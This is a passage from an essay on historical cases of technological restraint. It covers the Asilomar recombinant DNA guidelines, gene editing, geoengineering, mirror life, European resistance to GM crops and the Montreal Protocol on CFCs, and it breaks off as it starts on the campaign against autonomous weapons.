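The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) allowed most work to resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. The lowest of four containment levels required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Researchers would also use biological containment, meaning bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. With weaker hosts, they could use simpler laboratories. For example, work with purified, harmless pieces of viral DNA would require moderate containment at first,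 and low containment once safer hosts became available.

A few experiments stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, with physical containment levels P1 to P4 and biological containment levels EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that by then the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Voluntary restraint lasted until official rules replaced it, but it might not have lasted much longer.

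### Cambridge, Congress and the loosening of the rules

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for the research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to hold off, and the council extended the moratorium by three months while a board of local citizens studied the question. The board recommended letting the work continue under safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH rules, Time's *Doomsday* reported.

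The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes one as an interim measure that would have extended the NIH safety requirements to private laboratories for two years. But the House and Senate versions conflicted over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Scientists also lobbied against the bills. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* mentions a letter to Congress in which 137 participants at one conference opposed Senator Edward Kennedy's version. None of the bills became law. Instead, federal agencies used their existing powers to bring private laboratories under the guidelines.

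A workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 reviewed what was known about *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, and experts came to dismiss the fear that it could become an epidemic pathogen. New guidelines that took effect on 2 January 1979 exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. By about 1982, little central oversight remained. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

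The loosening followed the plan agreed at Asilomar, which was to start with the strictest standards and change them as evidence came in. But the 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for revision. The committee began rewriting them within a year but did not finish until 1979, partly because critics challenged how NIH was making the changes. Some restrictions also delayed the experiments that would have shown how large the risks were.

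### Why researchers obeyed

The microbiologist Michael Imperiale says in Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work in the 1970s. They met at the same conferences and relied on one another for enzymes, plasmids and viruses, which gave suppliers some influence. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share his hybrid viruses with laboratories that would not agree to take precautions, even when Watson listed ways to force him to.

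Walters emphasises money. Most of the funding was federal, and researchers knew they could lose their grants if they broke the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH penalised him on his existing grants and, for three years, made it harder for him to win new ones. But the threat of losing grants explains why scientists followed the guidelines better than it explains why they observed the moratorium, since NIH had no rule to enforce in 1974. The moratorium must have depended more on reputation and on the expectation of a decision within months.

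Fear of outside control probably encouraged compliance too. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, recalls warning the scientists that others would step in if they did not take the lead. A researcher who ignored the halt would have risked the whole field's freedom, and colleagues would have had good reason to resent it.

There was also little money to be made yet. The Asilomar statement noted that the new techniques had not yet had any practical application, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first company built on them, until 1976. The 2023 open letter on AI training, by contrast, asked companies already selling products to hold back. Compliance with the DNA rules became less reliable once scientists had a valuable result to compete for. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that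 NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. They repeated the work with a certified one, and their directors announced the success that May without mentioning the breach.

Finally, scientists gave up little by complying. The halt lasted seven months and covered a small part of molecular biology, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. Because all these conditions were present at once, we can't tell from this case which mattered most. It also provides little evidence about whether the same scientists would have complied if Berg had asked them to wait ten years.

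### The case against self-regulation

Before the Asilomar meeting ended, members of the activist group Science for the People, several of them molecular biologists, argued in an open letter to the participants that the field could not wisely regulate itself. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

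*CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the organisers excluded ethics and deliberate misuse from the agenda and concentrated on keeping organisms inside the laboratory. They did not address what would happen when companies released modified organisms on purpose, who would own them or how they would affect farmers. All of these questions came up later in the fight over modified crops. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this style of self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

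The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH, which paid for most of the research, should not also police it. NIH answered some of its critics' complaints by holding public hearings, publishing its records and, from late 1978, adding more non-scientists to its committee.

The criticism is strongest on the subjects the meeting left out, such as patents, farming and biological weapons. On laboratory safety, the Cambridge citizens' board heard the evidence itself and reached rules close to the scientists' own. If anything, the narrow guest list made the scientists' rules too strict. Molecular biologists dominated the meeting, and many had little experience with dangerous germs. Fredrickson thought that more experts on infection would have recognised sooner how unlikely an epidemic of laboratory *E. coli* was. A wider agenda would have been fairer to the public, but the participants could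 hardly have settled all those subjects in three and a half days.

### Heritable gene editing and the 2018 breach

In March 2015, forty years after Asilomar, a group that included Berg and his fellow signatory David Baltimore proposed another moratorium, this time a worldwide one on heritable changes to human DNA. CRISPR, a technique developed in 2012, had made it cheap to change DNA at a chosen spot, and if someone edits an embryo, the child can pass the change on to later generations. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus", but they did not say who would decide when society had reached it.

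In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no real penalties, and investigators said he had forged an ethics approval. A few American scientists had known of his plans but did not warn the public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

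He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic, some private money and skills that thousands of people had by then, so a funding agency could not stop him by refusing a grant. Concern for his reputation did not stop him either, because he seems to have expected acclaim for being first. The condemnation that followed may have deterred others, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. No further births from such embryos had come to light by the end of 2025.

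A demand that nobody do something even once fails with a single offender, though one known offender in seven years would be a good record for most rules. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries responded by asking governments, which can punish offenders, to commit to a moratorium for a fixed period. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised $30 million from investors to study heritable editing, though it said it would not proceed unless the research showed the technique to be safe.

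### Two cancelled geoengineering experiments

Some scientists want to study whether spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could cool the Earth. Opponents fear side effects and think the prospect of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Outside groups applied most of the pressure against this research, but they directed it at universities, which cared about their reputations.

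SPICE, a project by British universities, planned to test the equipment in 2011 by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The team postponed the flight that September, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it. The project's leader cancelled the test in 2012, citing a conflict of interest because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a balloon. Harrison therefore estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by only 10 to 30 percentage points.

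Harvard's SCoPEx project met more direct resistance. In 2021 its researchers wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test their equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded in a public letter that they stop. About a month later Harvard's own advisory committee put the flight on hold, and the university ended the project in 2024. Harrison estimates the campaign's influence at 30 to 60 points, mainly because the committee's decision came so soon after the letter.

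Scientists had been restraining one another long before these protests. Until 2006 an informal taboo kept most of them from publishing on geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Then the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published an article that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 the annual number had passed 50. Concern for reputation can hold a field back until a scientist with enough standing ignores the taboo. AI Impacts adds that most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering in 2023, which made public money for experiments scarce.

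Blocking two university projects did not bind anyone else. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released a few grams of sulphur from balloons in Mexico, and the Mexican government moved to ban such experiments the following January. In May 2025 a British government research agency announced about £57 million for work on climate cooling, including small outdoor experiments. That October the private company Stardust raised $60 million. Lack of funding had been the main restraint on this research, so the restraint weakened when funders changed their minds.

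### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. DNA twists to the right and cells build their proteins from left-handed parts, and a mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. The scientists warned that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to stop such an organism, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves and had given it up.

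The campaign has advanced quickly even though mirror organisms do not exist. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not support creating them, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to ECOticias. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be pursuing one.

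This resembles 1974 in that few laboratories have the skills, they depend on outside funding, and hardly anyone expects to profit from a complete mirror bacterium. *Risky Business*, by the policy group NTI, cites the lack of practical benefit as one reason to make rules early. But the restraint has not been tested much, because nobody can yet build a mirror cell. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) puts that ability perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

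Scientists agree much less about restricting the steps that lead to a mirror cell. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones, so they could make good drugs, and laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would help drug makers but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes how researchers argued in *Nature* in September 2025 over where research should stop. They would give up almost nothing under a ban on the finished organism, but a ban on the ribosome would end research that some of them value.

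In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and let more people attempt it. If so, pledges from today's specialists and their funders will cover a shrinking share of the people able to create it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards government action, much as the 1974 letter led to the NIH guidelines. But rules on mirror life would have to hold for far longer, and a single breach could be irreversible.

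## Commercial value: genetically modified crops and ozone-depleting chemicals

The biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 had no products to sell. By 1996 Monsanto, an American chemical company, and its rivals were selling crop seeds made with the same methods, and worldwide sales rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. European campaigners still kept these crops out of most of the continent's fields and shops. Other campaigners had earlier opposed the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and governments eventually ended nearly all production.

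An industry's sales are a poor guide to how well it can resist a campaign, because they don't show how much a ban would hurt producers and consumers, or who sells the substitutes. Producers lose profits and their investment in factories and research, and consumers lose whatever made the product cheaper or better than the alternatives. Both losses shrink if a substitute exists. A firm may even gain from a ban if it sells the substitute, but will probably fight if its rivals do.

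### How Europe turned against modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory. Most early GM crops either survived a weedkiller, so farmers could spray the whole field, or made a protein that kills insects.

Green politicians and environmental groups had questioned genetic modification since the 1980s, but few people paid attention. *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) describes a French debate that involved only a small circle of people until late 1996. Earlier that year, two British supermarket chains had started selling tomato purée made from modified tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and they sold well.

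A trigger event is an accident, scandal or discovery that quickly raises public concern about a technology. Europe had three within a year. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assurances that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments of modified soya arrived, mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not avoid it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, recalls that newspapers went from celebrating this to warning of eugenics and designer babies within days.

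None of these events showed that a modified crop had hurt anybody. BSE destroyed trust in the officials who were now vouching for GM food, even though the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. In France, scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood had similarly damaged trust in officials. A campaign can therefore benefit from a disaster in a different industry, as long as the public blames the same regulators.

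Environmental groups campaigned against GM crops by blocking ships, sending out mass mailings, suing, and calling Monsanto "Monsatan". Farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations joined them. Bonny reports that Greenpeace's French branch recovered from serious financial trouble largely through its work against GM crops.

Gaskell compared European surveys from 1996 and 1999. Among people with a settled view, the share who opposed GM food rose from 39 to 53 per cent. These figures leave out everyone who skipped a question or gave an unusual mix of answers. Among everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 per cent. If the campaign caused the change, its main effect was therefore to make supporters unsure. Opinion also differed widely between countries. In 1999, opponents made up 81 per cent of people with a settled view in Greece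 but only 25 per cent in the Netherlands.

People expressed stronger opposition to genetically modified food when the question was blunter. In 2001, 71 per cent of people in the European Union (EU) agreed with the statement "I do not want this kind of food", according to Bonny, and 95 per cent wanted the right to choose.

### From national bans to a European halt

In December 1996 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize made by the Swiss company Novartis, although several governments objected. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy promptly banned it. *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) reports that EU scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified in April 1997, but the other governments declined to overturn them. It adds that in September the Commission was still demanding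 that all three countries lift their bans.

Supermarkets acted next. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, leafleted shoppers at other chains, and by spring 1999 the large British supermarkets and several food manufacturers had followed Iceland. Gaskell thinks they acted more to protect their competitive position than out of concern for safety.

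Supermarkets gave in so easily because they saved little by using modified soya. If soya accounts for a penny of the price of a £1 packet of biscuits, and unmodified soya costs 10 per cent more, switching adds a tenth of a penny to the cost of the packet. If a worried shopper goes to a rival instead, the supermarket loses that shopper's whole weekly spending. It has no stake in the seed company's profits, so even a small risk to its reputation outweighs the saving.

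The withdrawals then made the public more worried. People in Gaskell's British focus groups took them as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years. Consumers also had little reason to defend the products, because the new traits saved farmers money or labour but the food looked and tasted the same, and apart from the tomato purée it was rarely noticeably cheaper. Gaskell calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. Europeans in the same surveys strongly supported medicines made with modified bacteria, and many accepted some risk for the benefit.

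On 25 June 1999 a group of governments led by France and Greece declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules. An approval needed 62 of the 87 votes shared among the EU's 15 governments, weighted roughly by population. France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg together had 30, which left at most 57 in favour. The law allowed the Commission to approve a crop by itself if governments could not agree, as it had done with the Novartis maize, but after two years of national bans it chose not to.

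Campaigners therefore needed to win over only a few governments, and they already had allies in those of France, Germany and Italy, where Green parties were in the governing coalitions by then. In the EU, a few reluctant states could use the need for agreement to stop the technology, whereas in the landmine talks such states could use it to stop a ban.

Harrison, who examined these protests in more depth than any other case, estimates that they made the European halt 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. The top of that range seems high, because Austria and Denmark were sceptical before the protests grew, and BSE would have damaged trust in food regulators anyway. But without a campaign, distrust of beef inspectors might not have spread to soya. Harrison also notes that the industry had plenty of money to defend itself. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

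Some activists targeted companies directly by destroying crops in test fields. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Vandalism made trials more expensive, but the halt on approvals had also removed much of the reason to run them.

The EU passed the stricter rules in 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004. Food made from GM crops now had to carry a label even if processing had removed all the modified DNA, as it does in refined soya oil. Accidental traces below 0.9 per cent were exempt. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed needed no label.

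The labelling rule has probably kept more GM food off the shelves than the halt did, though it sounds milder. The halt applied only to new products and ended after five years. The rule still lets shoppers identify GM food, which most of them said they did not want, so supermarkets have little reason to stock it.

The exemption for animal products shows how much substitutes mattered. A biscuit maker could buy unmodified soya or use another ingredient, but European livestock farmers depended on large soya imports from North and South America, where GM varieties were taking over. Replacing all of those imports would have been expensive, so Europe kept buying GM feed. This also counts against the suspicion, common among American officials, that Europe was simply protecting its farmers from competition, because a protectionist policy would have restricted imports first.

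### Why the demand failed in the United States

American opponents wanted restrictions too, but they started late. Farmers planted fifteen times as much land with GM seed in 1998 as in 1996, according to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a workshop of the Council on Foreign Relations. By the time opposition became visible in 1999, more than half the soya crop and a third of the maize and cotton were modified. A halt would have taken the seed away from American farmers who were already using it, while most European farmers had never planted it.

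In the 1980s American regulators decided to judge a new food by its properties rather than by how it was made. They therefore didn't require a label just because a food was genetically modified (GM), and few shoppers knew they were buying GM food. By late 1999 about 60 per cent of the food in American grocery stores came from GM crops, but in a survey that August only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold any, and fewer than 3 per cent knew that this included soya beans.

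The political system also gave opponents fewer chances to block the crops. Three federal agencies shared the approvals, and no state could veto them. Americans had not been through anything like BSE. The closest thing to a trigger event came in May 1999, when researchers at Cornell University reported that, in a laboratory, pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. The butterfly became a symbol for opponents, and the government asked farmers to plant buffer strips, but the crop stayed on sale.

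*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* offers good evidence against the view that the difference is cultural, with Europeans cautious and Americans enterprising. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American rules on health and the environment were generally stricter than European ones. As late as 1989, a campaign drove Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, off the American market on thin evidence of a cancer risk. European regulators became more cautious after a run of scandals, and American regulators might have done the same after similar scandals.

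Lobbying helped the seed companies, which spent more than $140 million on it in the United States between 1998 and 2003, by Harrison's figures. But it could not protect a product whose main buyers were worried about their brands. Monsanto sold American farmers a beetle-resistant GM potato, then withdrew it in 2001 after McDonald's and McCain Foods, the world's largest maker of chips, announced that they would not use GM potatoes. A few companies buy much of the American potato crop, and non-GM potatoes were easy to get, so the campaign worked much as it had in British supermarkets. By contrast, soya and maize go mostly into animal feed, oil, starch and fuel, where no famous brand is at risk.

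Campaigners had more success with labelling, which 81 per cent of Americans supported in a *Time* poll in January 1999. *A Tale of Two Continents* (Meeus, 2020) describes how Vermont, Maine and other states passed or debated labelling laws. In 2016 Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national disclosure rule. By then so much American food contained GM ingredients that retailers could hardly stop selling products because they carried a label.

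In 2026 American farmers planted GM varieties on 92 per cent of their maize land and 94 per cent of their land for upland cotton, the main American type, according to USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%* (2026). They planted herbicide-resistant seed on 95 per cent of their soya land.

### How well the European restrictions have lasted

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's policy at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay by halting approvals, and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. By the time it ruled, the halt had been over for two years and the new labelling law was in force.

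European governments still could not agree on individual crops. The Commission went back to approving products on its own, nine of them by May 2006, and each approval drew attention to the disagreement. In 2015 the EU settled for letting members ban the cultivation of crops it had approved. Meeus explains that members could now cite socio-economic reasons or public policy, and no longer had to claim a danger to health or the environment. More than half of them used the new right within months.

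Only one GM crop is now approved for cultivation in the EU, an insect-resistant maize called MON810 that Spanish farmers have grown since 1998, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025). ANSES, the French food safety agency, counted 70,317 hectares of it in 2024, nearly all in Spain and the rest in Portugal. That was up from 48,225 hectares in 2023. GM crops covered a record 216 million hectares worldwide in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, so the EU grows roughly one hectare in every 3,000.

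The Commission still allows some GM imports, and in March 2026 it renewed permission to sell products of a modified maize called T25 (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/518* (2026)). In Gaskell's surveys, Europeans were neutral about growing GM crops and objected to eating them, yet the strictest surviving restriction is on growing them. A government loses little by banning cultivation when few of its farmers want the seed, and the ban does not raise the price of meat.

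Public concern has probably faded. In a 2019 EU survey, 27 per cent of people picked GM ingredients from a list of food worries, according to *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019), published by ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology. The 71 per cent figure from 2001 came from a quite different question, so comparing the two does not show how much concern has changed. People may worry less because they seldom see GM food in shops.

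Gene editing has since put more strain on the rules than the WTO did. It can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM law covered plants made this way. But some edited plants have the same DNA as plants that could arise naturally, so no laboratory test can tell them apart. The EU cited this enforcement problem as one reason for the new rules in *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), a regulation the European Parliament and Council adopted on 17 June.

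The regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have come from nature or conventional breeding, with limits on their size and number. Once the authorities have verified that a plant qualifies, it counts as an ordinary plant. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that category 1 seed will carry a label, but the food will not need the GM label, and organic farmers may not use the plants. The rest go into category 2 and stay under the GM rules. Crops with genes from species they cannot breed with also stay under those rules, and they include almost all the crops that Europeans argued about in the 1990s.

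Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. These two traits made the first GM crops useful to farmers but did not interest shoppers. Supporters of the new rules talk instead about drought resistance and, in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), low-gluten wheat. They seem to have learned from the first campaign that a crop needs a benefit shoppers can see.

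Opponents regard the regulation as a serious defeat. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. According to the *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the regulation took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission was still collecting comments on the detailed rules in September 2026. The restrictions on the original crops have lasted more than 25 years, but campaigners have failed to extend them to the technology that may replace those crops.

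### The science of food safety

The GM foods on the market are as safe to eat as their conventional counterparts. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of those on sale in May 2000. A much larger review by the National Academies in 2016 compared decades of health data from North America and western Europe, where people eat very different amounts of GM food, and found no sign of harm. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from 25 years of EU-funded research.

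European campaigners therefore won lasting restrictions even though the fear that moved the public most was mistaken. They also had objections that these reviews do not settle. Relying on one weedkiller does produce resistant weeds, as recognised in the 2026 regulation, and whether a few companies should control the seed supply is a political question. The adoption of a demand does not show that it was well founded, because adoption depends on what people believe they would lose and whom they trust. The campaign against CFCs used some of the same methods, including pressure on shops and brands, and its central scientific claim was right.

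### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about CFCs. These gases are cheap, don't burn and are harmless to breathe, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. Because almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer.

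American environmental groups publicised the hypothesis before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, and many shoppers stopped buying aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of polishes and insect sprays, dropped CFCs from its products. In 1977 American agencies announced a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also adopted bans. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of these early bans by 5 to 25 percentage points.

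Consumers gave up almost nothing, because they could use a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray, and manufacturers could fill aerosol cans with other gases, some of them cheaper than CFCs. There was no ready substitute for CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and the bans did not cover those uses, which kept growing. By the mid-1980s world CFC production had returned to about its level before the scare.

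Chemical companies could have developed replacements for CFCs sooner. DuPont, the American firm that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for replacements in the 1970s but largely stopped after 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The replacements would cost several times as much, and no customer would pay for them while CFCs remained legal. Companies therefore had little reason to develop a substitute before a ban, although campaigners often hear that a ban must wait for a substitute.

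In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by a large fraction every spring. The "ozone hole" was both a warning shot and a trigger event, since it showed the feared damage on a scale that no model had predicted. Harrison considers it crucial, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its role in the treaty talks because scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole. It probably mattered more to the public and to the later tightening of the treaty than to the treaty's original terms.

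By 1986 DuPont had come to support international limits on CFCs. They made up only about 2 per cent of its sales, and it was better placed than most competitors to make the replacements. A worldwide rule would also bind foreign producers, who had gained from the American ban on CFC aerosols. With the right rule, expensive substitutes made by a few companies could replace a cheap product that many companies made.

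The American government had its own reasons to support the treaty. Harrison cites an estimate that the treaty's limits would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had joined. The United States therefore had little reason for the usual fear in arms control, that one side will give something up while the other cheats.

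### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. Companies could meet this modest demand mostly by cutting waste and the remaining aerosols. The treaty also provided for regular scientific reviews, after which members could tighten the limits.

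In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and two years later industrial countries moved their deadline to 1996. Friends of the Earth had meanwhile organised a boycott of CFC aerosols in Britain, where the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. Harrison thinks this helped strengthen the treaty but puts the protesters' influence at only 1 to 10 points, since companies may have changed sides because CFC replacements now looked profitable.

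The treaty's trade measures discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and then stop selling to them. They also agreed to refuse imports from non-members of refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty would lose its suppliers and many of its export markets, and its losses grew as more governments joined. The landmine treaty has no comparable trade measures, so a state that stays out damages only its reputation.

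Trade restrictions alone might have pushed poorer countries into making their own CFCs. China and India, which had huge populations without refrigerators, held off joining the Montreal Protocol until richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the switch away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

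Compliance with the treaty has been very good, though not perfect. Members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, where taxes and the phase-out had raised the price. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its last CFC plants in 2000 with foreign funding.

The most serious known breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although production was supposed to have ended in 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China, and investigators found Chinese foam factories that used the banned gas because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists could detect the problem without inspecting factories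 because the gas shows up in air samples taken in other countries.

Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Hardly anyone lobbies to bring CFCs back, because chemical companies have built their business on the replacements. European restrictions on GM crops never gained similar industry support. Seed companies still earn their money from GM crops elsewhere, and they have kept asking Europe to open its market.

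Hydrofluorocarbons, the most common replacements for CFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down as well, and by then the chemical companies had newer refrigerants to sell.

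## A test of the criteria: the campaign against autonomous weapons

By the end of 2017, several scholars had used the history of landmines, lasers and older weapons to predict how the campaign against autonomous weapons would go. There are now nine more years of events to compare with their predictions.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in Hammerton's *LAWS Need Laws*. To engage a target is to attack it. A drone is autonomous if somebody launches it towards a stretch of road and its software finds and hits any truck there, but not if a pilot steers it into a truck by video link.

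Many weapons fall between these two. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck, jamming cuts the video link, and software steers the drone over the last 500 metres. The pilot chose the target, so most people would not call this drone autonomous. But a drone of the same model, running the same program, could lose the truck behind a barn and lock on to a different one, and then the software would have chosen the target.

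Governments define autonomous weapons very differently. Horowitz and Macdonald noted in 2017 that some guided weapons already seemed to select targets after launch, while Britain counted only systems with advanced cognitive abilities as autonomous. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its working paper described these as weapons that nobody could switch off once started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would have given up almost nothing by accepting the ban.

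The definition also determines whether a ban would cover weapons that already exist. Human Rights Watch told diplomats in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Crootof proposed defining autonomous weapons as those that can select and attack targets using information they have gathered, and concluded that several armies already had such weapons. Israel's Harpy, for example, on sale since the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Under Crootof's definition, a ban would take away weapons that armies already owned, as the landmine treaty did.

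### From the landmine coalition to Geneva

Ten organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. Several of these organisations and two of the campaign's leaders, Jody Williams and Mary Wareham, had belonged to the landmine coalition. By 2017 the campaign had 64 member organisations in 28 countries. It argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians, as the laws of war require.

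In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". Thousands of people signed it, including many AI researchers, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The signatories warned that these weapons would need no rare materials and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase moves attention from the machine to the person, who must have enough information and time to make a real decision. An operator who has ten seconds to approve each target a computer proposes, and approves them all, has only nominal control. Horowitz and Macdonald objected that the phrase merely shifted the argument to the word "meaningful". The Pentagon asks instead for "appropriate levels" of human judgement.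 By 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks was using "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows. More governments can accept that wording because each can decide what the context requires.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that produced the laser protocol and failed to ban landmines. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal expert group first met in November 2017.

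### What the scholars predicted

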